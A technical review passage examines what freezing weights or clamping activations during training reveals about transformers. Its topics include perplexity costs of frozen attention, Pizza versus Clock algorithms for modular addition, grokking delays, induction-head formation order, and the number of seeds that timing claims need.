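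| Network | Log perplexity | Perplexity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.78 | 16.1 | |
| Frozen query-key attention | 3.07 | 21.5 | 34% |
| Static random attention | 3.73 | 41.7 | 159% |

Static attention therefore falls well short of the fully trained model. Frozen query-key attention does much better, but its 34% increase in perplexity is still substantial. The increase was about 10% on Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, where its perplexity was 23.3 against 21.1 for the fully trained model (log perplexity 3.15 against 3.05). The frozen model also processed 24% more text per second there, so the gap might have been narrower after equal training time.

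Part of the gap between the standard and frozen models may come from the frozen models having fewer trainable weights. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) compared simplified forms of attention in language models with matched numbers of parameters. A variant whose attention still depended on the input sequence scored about two percentage points higher on LAMBADA, the last-word test, than two variants with fixed patterns. Removing mixing between positions altogether did far more damage, and restoring it in only some layers recovered much of the loss. A fixed pattern thus keeps much of the benefit of attention, but dependence on the input adds something that more parameters don't replace.

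Ordinary attention heads vary in how much their attention depends on the input. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 144 heads normally for half of its training. They then picked the heads whose attention varied least between inputs and fixed each one's attention shares at their average, while its value and output matrices continued to train. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised the final perplexity by 0.8%, and fixing half raised it by 2.5%. Fixing a randomly chosen half raised it by 3.6%.

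The exact patterns made a fairly small difference in a single set of runs. With a quarter of the heads fixed, random patterns based on position raised perplexity by about 0.8%, compared with 0.7% for the averaged patterns. With half of the heads fixed, the increases were about 3.2% and 2.6%.

Timing made a far larger difference. Fixing a quarter of the heads at the end of training, with no chance for the network to adapt, raised perplexity by 8.2%. Fixing them between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised it by only about 0.7%, because the rest of the network had time to adjust, which removed more than nine-tenths of the damage. The small final increase is therefore a poor measure of how much the model had been relying on those heads.

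A model that mixes fixed and ordinary heads can also retrieve information well. Li and colleagues adapted their models to a task with eight key-value pairs per sequence, then tested them with 64. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed scored 54.4%, while the ordinary one scored less than 30%. Dong and colleagues measured the 11% in a network where every head was static. When only some heads are static, the others can look up the information.

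### When freezing attention costs nothing

Freezing attention can improve a network if ordinary training makes poor use of attention. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark with long inputs. They froze all the attention weights at random values, including the value and output matrices. In another condition, they also froze the feed-forward layers.

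| Task | Ordinary training | Attention frozen | Attention and feed-forward frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, read pixel by pixel | 50.3% | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| PathFinder | 67.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ListOps | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Document retrieval | 78% | 78% | 67% |
| Text classification | 65% | 65% | 66% |

Freezing attention did no harm on four of the five tasks, and it helped on CIFAR-10. Performance fell to chance only on PathFinder, where the model must decide whether a line connects two points in an image. Taken alone, the other four results suggest that those tasks don't need learned attention.

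Training the attention layers can still help, though. Coser and colleagues also trained the same networks in two stages, first to fill in hidden parts of the inputs, without labels or extra data, and then on the labelled task. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 72%. When they kept only the attention weights, their normalisation and the embedding from the first stage and reset the rest to random values, accuracy was 71.4%. Keeping the feed-forward layers, normalisation and embedding instead gave 49.5%, no better than starting from scratch. They conclude that labels alone are a poor signal for learning where to attend.

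Freezing attention did no harm on CIFAR-10, then, because the attention layers had learned little that was useful under ordinary training. A freeze that does little harm can mean either that the frozen part was unnecessary or that ordinary training failed to make use of it. These explanations are hard to tell apart unless someone has found a better way to train the network.

### Do the feed-forward layers store the facts?

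The pattern reverses for memorisation. Dong and colleagues trained two-layer networks to memorise arbitrary associations. Networks with frozen feed-forward layers recalled 19% of them (1.13 bits per trainable weight), while those with frozen query-key attention recalled 69% (2.25 bits per trainable weight). Networks with static attention also did much better than those with frozen feed-forward layers. Dong and colleagues infer that the feed-forward layers are largely responsible for memorisation.

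But freezing the feed-forward layers also removes far more trainable weights than freezing attention does. Both networks memorised from the same list, so dividing each one's recall by its bits per weight shows that the network with frozen feed-forward layers had about 55% as many trainable weights as the other. If it had also stored 2.25 bits per weight, it would have recalled about 38% of the list. Having fewer trainable weights therefore explains the drop from 69% to 38%, but not the further drop to 19%.

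One plausible reason is that arbitrary associations need trainable non-linear functions. Suppose the network has to store a value for each pair of numbers, as in the version Zhong and Andreas used. If attention only adds up a contribution from each number, the score for an answer to the pair (a, b) has the form u(a) + w(b). Suppose also that the answer is "yes" for (1, 1) and (2, 2) and "no" for (1, 2) and (2, 1). The scores for "yes" on the first two pairs add up to u(1) + u(2) + w(1) + w(2), as do those on the other two, so "yes" can't score higher on both of the first pairs and lower on both of the others. A trained feed-forward layer can separate the two groups by responding to particular combinations of numbers. A frozen one responds to random combinations, which the embeddings and attention can only partly use.

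The feed-forward layers are therefore an efficient place to store associations, but not the only one. Recall of 19% is far too high for guessing, so the embeddings and attention weights stored a good deal by themselves. Training the query and key matrices along with everything else raised storage from 2.25 to 2.98 bits per weight, and Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and the feed-forward layers collaborate in memorisation.

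The learning rate may have contributed too. Dong and colleagues trained every network in this comparison for 10,000 steps at the same rate, but a rate that suits a fully trainable network may not suit one with random feed-forward layers. Sweeping the learning rate for each variant, as they did in their retrieval experiment, would address this. A parameter-matched control would involve freezing an equal number of weights elsewhere, or widening the network with frozen feed-forward layers until it had as many trainable weights as the network it is compared with.

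Interventions on trained models don't settle where memorisation happens either. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) bypasses attention in selected blocks of trained language models, keeps the feed-forward layers, and attributes memorisation mainly to attention in the deeper blocks. This experiment tests something different from Dong and colleagues', which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Bypassing attention can remove stored information, but it can also stop a model from retrieving information that is still there. Reciting a training text also requires a model to follow a long context as well as store associations.

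*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a design that separates storage from access more cleanly. It freezes both the input and output embeddings so they can't absorb the facts. In one version, a feed-forward layer that already contains a random set of facts goes into a one-layer transformer and stays frozen while the attention layer trains. In another, the attention layer trains first, on a dummy task in which every answer equals its question, and learns to pass the right token to the feed-forward layer despite distracting tokens. It is then frozen and combined with a feed-forward layer that holds a new set of facts. Correct answers about those facts must draw on the feed-forward layer, because the attention layer was never trained on them.

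## Whether a partly frozen network learns the same algorithm for modular addition

A partly frozen network can be as accurate as one trained normally and still compute its answers differently. To check this, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out how a trained network solves it. Modular addition is the most closely studied task of this kind.

Modular addition gives the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 possible pairs (a, b), so researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

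Networks trained on a small share of the pairs often grok, meaning they memorise the training pairs long before they get new ones right. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained small transformers on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. They soon fitted the training pairs but needed 54,160 epochs on average to generalise (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs). At six times the learning rate, they needed 7,800. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, attribute the late improvement to weight decay, which gradually removes what remains of the memorisation and leaves a cleaner, general solution.

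### Two ways to add on a circle

That solution usually places the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour circle, the number t sits at an angle of 30° × t, so its vector is (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two algorithms that start from such a circle.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles A and B. It uses the identities

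cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B.

For 2 + 4, the angles are 60° and 120°, and the result is (−1, 0), the position of 6. Every other pair with the answer 6 gives the same point. The identities multiply components of one vector by components of the other. Attention can do this multiplication because a head multiplies vectors by attention weights that depend on the input.

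The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead. Their midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)).

The vector's direction depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its length depends on the distance between them. The table shows five pairs whose answer is 6.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Length of midpoint | Pizza's score for 6 | Clock's score for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
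| 3 + 3 | 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 90° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 + 5 | 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 + 11 | 270° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 + 6 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The midpoints for 2 + 4 and 7 + 11 point in opposite directions, but doubling either angle gives 180°, the position of 6. A network can do the doubling approximately with absolute values. It turns a midpoint (x, y) into

(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2).

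The midpoint of 2 and 4, (0, 0.87), becomes (−0.87, 0), and that of 7 and 11, (0, −0.5), becomes (−0.5, 0). Both results lie in the direction of 6. A feed-forward layer can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Pizza therefore needs no multiplication, and attention only has to average the two inputs.

Pizza's drawback is that its signal for the correct answer weakens as the two numbers move apart, and disappears for 0 + 6. Networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes. With p = 59, the numbers 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other if each step is 1/59 of a turn, but they are neighbours if each step is 2/59. In the two-layer networks that He and colleagues analysed, the random starting values determine which step size each neuron ends up with. So two networks can use different circles and still run the same algorithm.

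### Fixing attention to be uniform

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the input pairs. One model had ordinary learned attention. Another gave both positions the same constant weight for every input, so the query and key weights had no effect, as if they were frozen at zero, while everything else trained. The static random attention of Dong and colleagues instead mixes positions in random proportions.

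Both networks learned to add. To tell which algorithm each had learned, the researchers defined two diagnostics:

- Gradient symmetricity: take a pair (a, b) and a possible answer c, and compute how the score for c would change with small changes to the embedding of a, and to the embedding of b. The measure is the cosine similarity of these two gradients, averaged over 100 random triples.
- Distance irrelevance: take the score that each pair gives to its correct answer. Divide the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, a − b, by their spread over all pairs.

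In an exact Pizza, the output depends only on the average of the two inputs, so the gradients are identical and the symmetricity is 1. In an exact Clock, the angle between the two gradients equals the angle between the two inputs, and the symmetricity, averaged over all pairs, is 0. Distance irrelevance is 0 if distance alone determines the score, as in an exact Pizza, and close to 1 if distance makes no difference. Zhong and colleagues found that distance irrelevance was typically below 0.4 in Pizza networks and above 0.4 in Clock networks.

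| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Pizza | 1 | 0 |
| Exact Clock | 0 | undefined, as all the scores are equal |
| Uniform attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Learned attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Learned attention, width 1,024 | 0.995 | 0.156 |
| Random transformer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Each measured row for uniform or learned attention describes a single trained network. The uniform-attention network appears to use the Pizza algorithm on both measures. When the researchers removed all but one circle from its embeddings, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, as expected for that algorithm. In the same test, the learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

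A larger set of runs mixed learned and uniform attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention tended towards the Clock and those with mostly uniform attention towards the Pizza, with a fairly sharp change between the two. In wider networks, this change occurred at a higher proportion of learned attention. The figures cover only runs that reached 100% test accuracy with circular embeddings, and only about a third of the successful one-layer runs had such embeddings.

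On this account, fixing attention changed the algorithm but not the accuracy. The feed-forward layer took over the non-linear step that attention would have performed, and this kind of compensation cannot be detected from accuracy. But learned attention does not guarantee a Clock. After several attempts, the researchers obtained a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that met their definition of a Pizza. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training a network with learned attention, but it faded as training continued.

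### The random transformer fits neither description well

Zhong and Andreas, who also worked on the earlier paper, applied both diagnostics to their random transformer. Each diagnostic gave 0.88, which they described as consistent with a Clock-like solution.

The original definitions support only half of that description. A distance irrelevance of 0.88 is well inside the Clock's range, but a gradient symmetricity of 0.88 is much closer to the uniform-attention network's 0.99 than to the learned-attention network's 0.33. Zhong and colleagues treat high symmetricity as a reason to rule out the Clock, although they set the threshold at 0.98, which the random transformer doesn't reach. In their experiments, most networks with circular embeddings had either low symmetricity or low distance irrelevance, but the random transformer has neither.

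High distance irrelevance is also weak evidence for a Clock. It means that the scores vary for reasons other than distance, which could also happen in a Pizza that uses many circles, because two numbers far apart on one circle are close together on another. Zhong and colleagues also tested simple networks that joined the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them. These networks had very high distance irrelevance, but their scores followed a different pattern from the Clock's.

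The diagnostics were developed mainly on one-layer networks with p = 59, whereas the random transformer had two layers and p = 199. The two values also do not determine what its frozen layers do with the circular embeddings. A more direct test would be to keep one circle at a time and check whether accuracy depends on distance.

### Did learned attention ever produce a Clock?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that uniform and learned attention produce the same algorithm after all. They downloaded the published Pizza and Clock networks and examined the inputs to the feed-forward layer's non-linear function. They grouped the neurons by the circle each neuron used and studied each group as a whole.

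In both networks, the pairs (a, b) filled a disc, the shape that results from averaging two points on a circle. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would have landed on the same point of a circle. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close, a dependence on distance that had supposedly distinguished the Pizza.

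A theorem in the same paper explains the disc. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a group, the group's inputs form a disc. If they vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the Clock's circle. The researchers report that trained networks overwhelmingly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, across hundreds of learned circuits.

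This finding is compatible with the earlier measurements because the two papers examine different stages of the calculation. The diagnostics describe a network's output scores and their gradients, and Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its pattern of outputs. The disc appears earlier, before the feed-forward layer has finished processing. Two networks could start from the same averaged vectors and then process them differently. Gradient symmetricity may also partly reflect the architecture, since with learned attention a change to an embedding alters the attention shares as well as the vectors they multiply.

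At a more abstract level, the two networks look alike even in their outputs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In the published Pizza network, for example, one group of neurons favours answers spaced about four apart. Other groups favour different spacings, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour.

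Whether the freeze changed the algorithm therefore depends on what counts as the same algorithm. If learned attention multiplies, uniform attention forces the feed-forward layer to do a different job. If it mostly averages, uniform attention is close to what the network would have learned, and the feed-forward layer's job hardly changes. The disc is evidence for the second reading for the first step of the calculation, but the differences in the diagnostics still need an explanation.

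### Freezing and the grokking delay

Freezing can also affect when a network generalises. Yildirim fixed attention at one third for each of three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) throughout training. Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, froze the query and key matrices of a two-layer transformer at orthonormal values, so their columns had length one and were at right angles to each other. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) describes a transformer whose feed-forward layer has four "experts" and a router that sends each token to one of them. In some runs the router stayed frozen at random values.

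| Fixed component | Runs that generalised: fixed, trained | Epochs needed: fixed | Epochs needed: trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shares, uniform | 10 of 10, 10 of 10 | no visible delay | 54,160 or 7,800 |
| Query and key weights, orthonormal | 4 of 5, 5 of 5 | 1,932 | 2,230 |
| Router, random | 4 of 5, 5 of 5 | about 27,500 | about 10,000 |

The epochs are means in the first row and medians in the others. The rows come from different networks and values of p, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

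With uniform attention, training and test accuracy rose together. Yildirim concludes that learned attention gives a network extra freedom to memorise pairs. But the delay also depends on the optimiser's settings. When Guerrero had the optimiser average gradient sizes over fewer past steps and added a short warm-up, the median for the fully trained network fell from 4,985 epochs to 2,230.

Yildirim also associates excess freedom with the Pizza algorithm, which Yildirim describes as relying on memorisation, and a more constrained network with the Clock algorithm. That is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which networks without learned attention learned the Pizza algorithm and generalised perfectly. Yildirim checked the networks by keeping only the five strongest frequencies, which preserved over 99% of test accuracy in successful configurations. This shows that the networks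 used circles, but not which of the two algorithms they learned. The benefit of uniform attention also depends on the task. When the task was combining permutations, where order matters, networks with uniform attention reached about 99% accuracy but learned no faster than networks with learned attention.

The orthonormal freeze made little measurable difference. One failure in five runs is too few to show that freezing made learning less reliable. In an earlier experiment, Guerrero ran the frozen network twice with the same seed and settings. One run ended at 62.3% without ever reaching the 95% threshold for grokking, while the other reached it at epoch 12,600. Training accuracy repeatedly collapsed and recovered in these networks, frozen or not, so the result of a single run depended heavily on when it stopped.

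Guerrero infers that the query and key weights "play no causal role" in grokking. The frozen runs support the weaker claim that grokking can happen without any learning in those weights. The network also joined the vectors from all three positions before its final layers, so those layers could combine a and b without relying on attention. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing either, because the frozen query and key weights were orthonormal, while the trained ones started from ordinary random values. In Guerrero's image experiments, the orthonormal frozen weights beat the ordinary trained ones by 1.69 percentage points over 12 seeds, so the starting values can matter as much as the learning.

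Freezing the router impaired learning more clearly. Four runs succeeded late, and the fifth was still at chance accuracy after 40,000 epochs. Yet when the researchers measured how computation was split between attention and the feed-forward layer, mainly on a different addition task, they found no statistical difference between random and learned routing. A freeze can therefore slow learning a great deal without noticeably changing this split.

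### Supplying the circle in advance

If much of the delay is time spent finding good codes for the numbers, supplying those codes should shorten it. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, tested this on a feed-forward network with p = 113, giving it each number in one of four fixed forms:

- a one-hot code, with a single 1 in the number's own place and 0 everywhere else
- the number in binary
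- the number's position on seven circles, with step sizes chosen in advance
- an embedding of the number from an OpenAI text model

The network grokked with the one-hot and OpenAI codes, while its test accuracy improved steadily with the binary codes. With the circular codes, it fitted the training pairs and generalised at the same time. The researchers tuned the learning rate, weight decay and starting scale separately for each code, so the codes weren't the only difference between the runs. They don't give the number of seeds.

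These inputs were fixed, but the network could still recode them. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out that with one-hot inputs, the first weight matrix works as a learned embedding. The one-hot network could therefore learn its own circles in that matrix, whereas the network with circular codes was given them in its inputs. The fast generalisation of the network with circular codes shows that the codes contain much of the solution, as the random transformer's dependence on trained embeddings also suggested.

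Xu and colleagues also developed GrokTransfer, which uses the embedding from a small trained network to initialise a larger one. The larger network's embedding is a product A·B, where A starts as the small network's table and B starts at random. Both continue to train, so the transferred embedding is not frozen. In an eight-layer transformer, this removed most of the delay and cut total training time to about a fifth, including the time to train the small network. Xu and colleagues give no seed count for this comparison either.

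The researchers took the small network's embedding at different points in training, and the larger network generalised almost perfectly with little delay only if the small one had already grokked. The embedding therefore carried over part of what the small network had learned, not just a convenient starting scale. Because A and B could both change after the transfer, the experiment doesn't show whether the larger network could have used the embedding unchanged.

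Xu and colleagues analysed a frozen transfer on a simpler task. The label is the product of two signs, hidden among many small noisy inputs, and a network with three hidden neurons can get at most 75% of cases right. They assumed that this network's learned weights had picked out three of the four useful patterns, kept those weights fixed, and trained a new layer on top. They proved that, under further conditions on the noise and the network's size, one step of gradient descent is very likely to fit all the training data and leave almost no test error.

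## Freezing layers for only part of training

Most of the freezes described so far lasted for all of training. They can show that a network learns a behaviour while some part is frozen, but not when during training that part's learning matters. To test timing, the experimenter freezes the part only from step s to step t, then compares the step at which the behaviour appears with the step at which it appears in ordinary training.

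Suppose a behaviour normally appears at step 10,000, and the experimenter freezes one layer for the first 1,000 steps. If the behaviour now appears at step 11,000, the other layers may have had nothing useful to learn until that layer was unfrozen. If it still appears at step 10,000, the layer's early learning either doesn't matter or is easy to make up. If it appears before step 1,000, the network didn't need that layer to learn. A delay of 5,000 steps is harder to interpret, because the freeze must have affected training long after it ended.

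Unfreezing a part of the network doesn't undo the compensation that happened elsewhere while it was frozen. In the two-weight network that learns to double its input, if a is frozen at 1 until b reaches 1.5 and both then train, they end near a = 1.21 and b = 1.65, instead of the 1.41 each that they reach without freezing. If the freeze lasts until b reaches 2, no error remains, so a stays at 1. The parts of the finished network can therefore contribute to the behaviour in different proportions than they would after ordinary training, even if the behaviour appears on time.

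### Which part of an induction head learns first

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) used temporary freezes to study the order in which the parts of an induction head form. The data are strings of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters follow one another with the frequencies found in a Shakespeare text, which the network can learn once for all strings. A few are trigger characters, and each string gives every trigger its own fixed successor, chosen at random. If "q" is a trigger and "m" follows it once, "m" follows it throughout that string, but in the next string the successor may be "f". The network can predict the successor only by looking back at what followed the trigger earlier in the string. When the triggers also varied between strings, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached about 95% accuracy on the successors of triggers that had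 already appeared in the string, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

For the freezing experiments, the researchers simplified the transformer. Each layer has one attention head. The embeddings, the unembedding, both value matrices and the first head's output matrix keep their random values throughout, and the query matrices stay at the identity. They also removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on the predictable successors. Three trainable matrices remain:

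- K₁, the first layer's key matrix, has to make each position attend to the one before it.
- K₂, the second layer's key matrix, has to match the current character to the position where the first head has written a copy of it.
- O₂, the second layer's output matrix, has to turn the character found there into a high score for that same character.

The random embeddings make these matrices easy to read. Two random unit vectors in 128 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical dot product of about 0.09, so a matrix can store many pairs of vectors with little interference. To check a pair, the researchers multiplied the matrix by the input vector and found which output vector best matched the result.

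They then froze some of the three matrices until iteration 300. While O₂ was frozen, the key matrices learned nothing. When the key matrices were frozen instead, O₂ learned the correct pairs by itself, but accuracy stayed poor. Once the key matrices were unfrozen, they learned too, and accuracy became nearly perfect. K₂ learned more easily with K₁ frozen than K₁ did with K₂ frozen, but training them together seemed to help both.

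### Why the output matrix comes first

Random key matrices give nearly uniform attention, so at first the second head passes on an average of the whole string. This average contains a weak clue to the right answer. If all 65 characters are equally common and the right answer has followed its trigger once, any given character appears about 3.9 times in 256 positions by chance, but the right answer appears about 4.9 times, because one position is certain to hold it. These counts vary by about two by chance, which hides the extra occurrence in a single string but averages out over many strings.

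Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent adds a multiple of

u_k·(m_k − m)ᵀ

to O₂ for each character k. Here u_k is the unembedding vector for k, m_k is the average input to O₂ over strings whose answer is k, and m is the average over all strings. The difference m_k − m consists mostly of the vector for k itself, so O₂ learns to turn k into a score for k. Accuracy stays poor because the head still can't pick out the right position in any particular string.

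The key matrices depend on O₂ for their gradient. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, with shares p and 1 − p, and that attending fully to one or the other would add v₁ or v₂ to the score of the correct answer. Raising the first position's attention score changes the head's contribution at the rate

p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂).

While O₂ is random, v₁ − v₂ is unrelated to which position holds the answer, so the updates to K₂ mostly cancel out. Once O₂ is trained, the position with the answer has the larger value, so the updates to K₂ add up.

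K₂ can learn while the first head still attends evenly, because the position after the trigger then receives a little of every earlier character, including the trigger. All later positions also receive some of the trigger, so once K₂ responds to it, the loss falls if the first head passes on only the previous character. This gives K₁ a useful gradient. Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps, on O₂, K₂ and K₁ in turn, can form the induction head in an idealised setting with one trigger, unlimited data and very wide vectors. The evidence that O₂ must be learned before the key matrices comes instead from the experiment in which those matrices failed to learn while O₂ was frozen.

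That requirement is specific to the simplified transformer, where no other trainable matrix lies between the second head's attention and the output. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers could form an induction head with every attention matrix frozen because their embeddings were trainable, and Dong and colleagues obtained one with permanently frozen query and key weights. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the weights of a more realistic two-layer transformer, accuracy and recall developed much as in the simplified one. This suggests that ordinary training follows a similar order, but they didn't test this by freezing weights in the more realistic model.

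### How many seeds a timing claim needs

A matrix that learns nothing for 300 iterations is a clear result, but a change in the number of steps is much harder to establish. In the addition runs described earlier, for example, a different seed reversed the effect of freezing the input layer. Those runs come from *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, in which Billa found that a network's internal vectors collapse into a few directions early in training, most strongly in the layers nearest the output. If learning proceeds from the output downwards, freezing the output layer during this collapse might do more harm than freezing the input layer.

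Billa tested this in a two-layer transformer that learned eight tasks at once, freezing one layer for the first 1,000 steps. A task counted as learned when accuracy was at least 50% for three checkpoints in a row. The table gives the step at which the model learned the hardest version of each task in one set of runs.

| Task | Nothing frozen | Output layer frozen | Input layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
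| Copying | 800 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Reversing | 700 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Comparing numbers | 300 | 900 | 600 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 2,500 | 300 |
| Sorting | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 |
| Multiplication | never | 84,000 | never |

Freezing the output layer delayed the learning of addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer sped it up by 8,000, which fits the hypothesis. The results for modular arithmetic are evidence against it, as are those for multiplication, which the network learned only when its output layer had been frozen. The parity and comparison results are not very informative, since guessing gives about 50% on both. Copying and reversing are more informative. The network learned neither task while either layer was frozen, but it learned both within 500 steps of the layer being unfrozen,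 as one would expect if both layers have to contribute.

Runs with nothing frozen also vary in when they learn the task. In Billa's main results, an unfrozen network of the same size learned the same addition task at step 7,500, which is 12,000 steps earlier than the unfrozen run in the table. That gap is larger than the apparent benefit of freezing the input layer.

Two runs that differ by 12,000 steps suggest a standard deviation, σ, of roughly 8,500. A common rule of thumb is that detecting a true difference Δ between two averages four times out of five takes about 16(σ/Δ)² runs in each condition. Detecting a difference of 14,000 steps would therefore take about 6 runs per condition, a difference of 8,000 would take 18, and a delay of 1,000, the length of the freeze, would take more than 1,100. This estimate of σ is crude, and elsewhere Billa reports a typical spread of 300 to 3,600 steps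 across three seeds on hard tasks. But even with a spread of 3,600, detecting a delay of 1,000 steps would take about 70 runs per condition.

Another problem is that the learning rate rose gradually from zero over the first 1,000 steps, the same period as the freeze. Unless the schedule restarted, the released layer made its first updates at the full rate, which could have disturbed training whichever layer it was. More seeds wouldn't fix this, but a control could freeze each layer for 1,000 steps later in training. A six-layer network showed no consistent difference between the layers either, and Billa concludes that the freezes are not reliable causal evidence for learning from the output downwards.

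### Holding activations fixed instead of weights

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened on activations throughout training, a method they call clamping. They trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on inputs such as "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B are images of handwritten characters and the correct label is 0. The labels change at random between inputs. In ordinary training, accuracy stays near 50% for a while, with the network's probability split between the two labels shown, then rises suddenly as induction heads form. A trained output matrix with unfocused attention would produce the same plateau, which fits the order that Bietti and colleagues found.

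One experiment shows why the researchers didn't simply freeze weights. They trained three networks from different seeds, then froze the first layer of each in a new network and trained the second layer, always from the first seed's starting values. All three first layers did the same job, but the second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed. Different first layers write their results in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn where to read them. Freezing a trained layer therefore affects when the next layer learns through both what the frozen layer computes and where it writes the result.

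A clamp replaces an intermediate result at every training step with the one an ideal part would produce. For example, it can make a first-layer head give all its attention to the previous position, whatever the head's weights and inputs are. When only a head's query and key weights are frozen, training can still change where the head attends by changing its inputs. Clamping prevents this form of compensation.

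Clamping also reverses the usual test, in which a part is frozen at random values and can't learn. These clamps instead supply the finished result of that part's learning from the start. If the other parts then learn quickly, they were slow in ordinary training because that part had not yet learned.

A product of three weights shows how this could explain the sudden rise in accuracy. Suppose the output is a·b·c, the target is 1, and each weight starts at 0.1. At first, the gradient for each weight is only about 0.01, because it is proportional to the product of the other two. Under gradient flow, the output takes about 8 units of time to reach 0.1 but less than 3 more to reach 0.99. If b and c are instead held fixed at 1, a approaches 1 smoothly from the start, and the output reaches 0.99 after 4.5 units.

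Singh and colleagues looked for a similar change in the transformer, using only one second-layer head to keep the analysis simple.

| Part supplied in finished form | How the loss falls |
|---|---|
| None | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one first-layer head | much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
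| Matching, as a perfect attention pattern in the second layer | smoothly from the start |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | almost smoothly |

They conclude that the sudden drop comes from three interacting parts: the first layer's contribution, the matching in the second layer, and the copying. Earlier explanations focused on the first two.

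Clamping could also separate the effects of different properties of the data. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more labels did the reverse. Bietti and colleagues had suggested a similar division based on their recall measurements. In their task, random triggers seemed to slow learning in the key matrices, and few or rare triggers seemed to slow it in the output matrix.

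Researchers can only clamp a part to a result they already know how to specify, and the clamp can stop that part from doing other useful work. Clamping all eight first-layer heads to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. A clamped run also doesn't show how a part develops in ordinary training. When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and gave each one perfect matching, the loss still fell suddenly from one checkpoint to the next. Copying can evidently develop smoothly when matching is available from the start, but abruptly when the two have to form together.

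### Layers that settle early

Older work froze layers during training because the layers seemed to have stopped changing. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared each layer's outputs during training with its outputs at the end. Their method keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each set of outputs, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets, and averages the correlations. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input generally reached their final form first, though the very top layers were an exception.

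They used this pattern in a method called Freeze Training, which freezes the layers one after another from the input upwards. In a twelve-layer network, for example, the third layer would stop training a quarter of the way through. In results averaged over ten runs, the method saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. More recent methods also freeze progressively. *TimelyFreeze* (2026) describes a system that gradually raises the share of frozen weights towards a target, to speed up training without sudden disruption.

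This order, from the input upwards, does not necessarily conflict with the order in the simplified transformer, where the output matrix learned first. Raghu and colleagues measured when a layer stops changing, while Bietti and colleagues tested when a matrix can begin to learn something useful. A layer that starts learning first could still be the last to settle. Comparing outputs also favours the lower layers somewhat, because a change in a lower layer usually changes the outputs of every layer above it.

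### Finished learning, or no need to learn?

If freezing a layer halfway through training does no harm, the layer didn't need to learn any more after that point, but it may have learned a great deal before it. In the two-weight network, freezing a at 1.414 after ordinary training does no harm, even though a did half the learning. Showing that a layer never needed to learn requires freezing it at its starting values from step 0.

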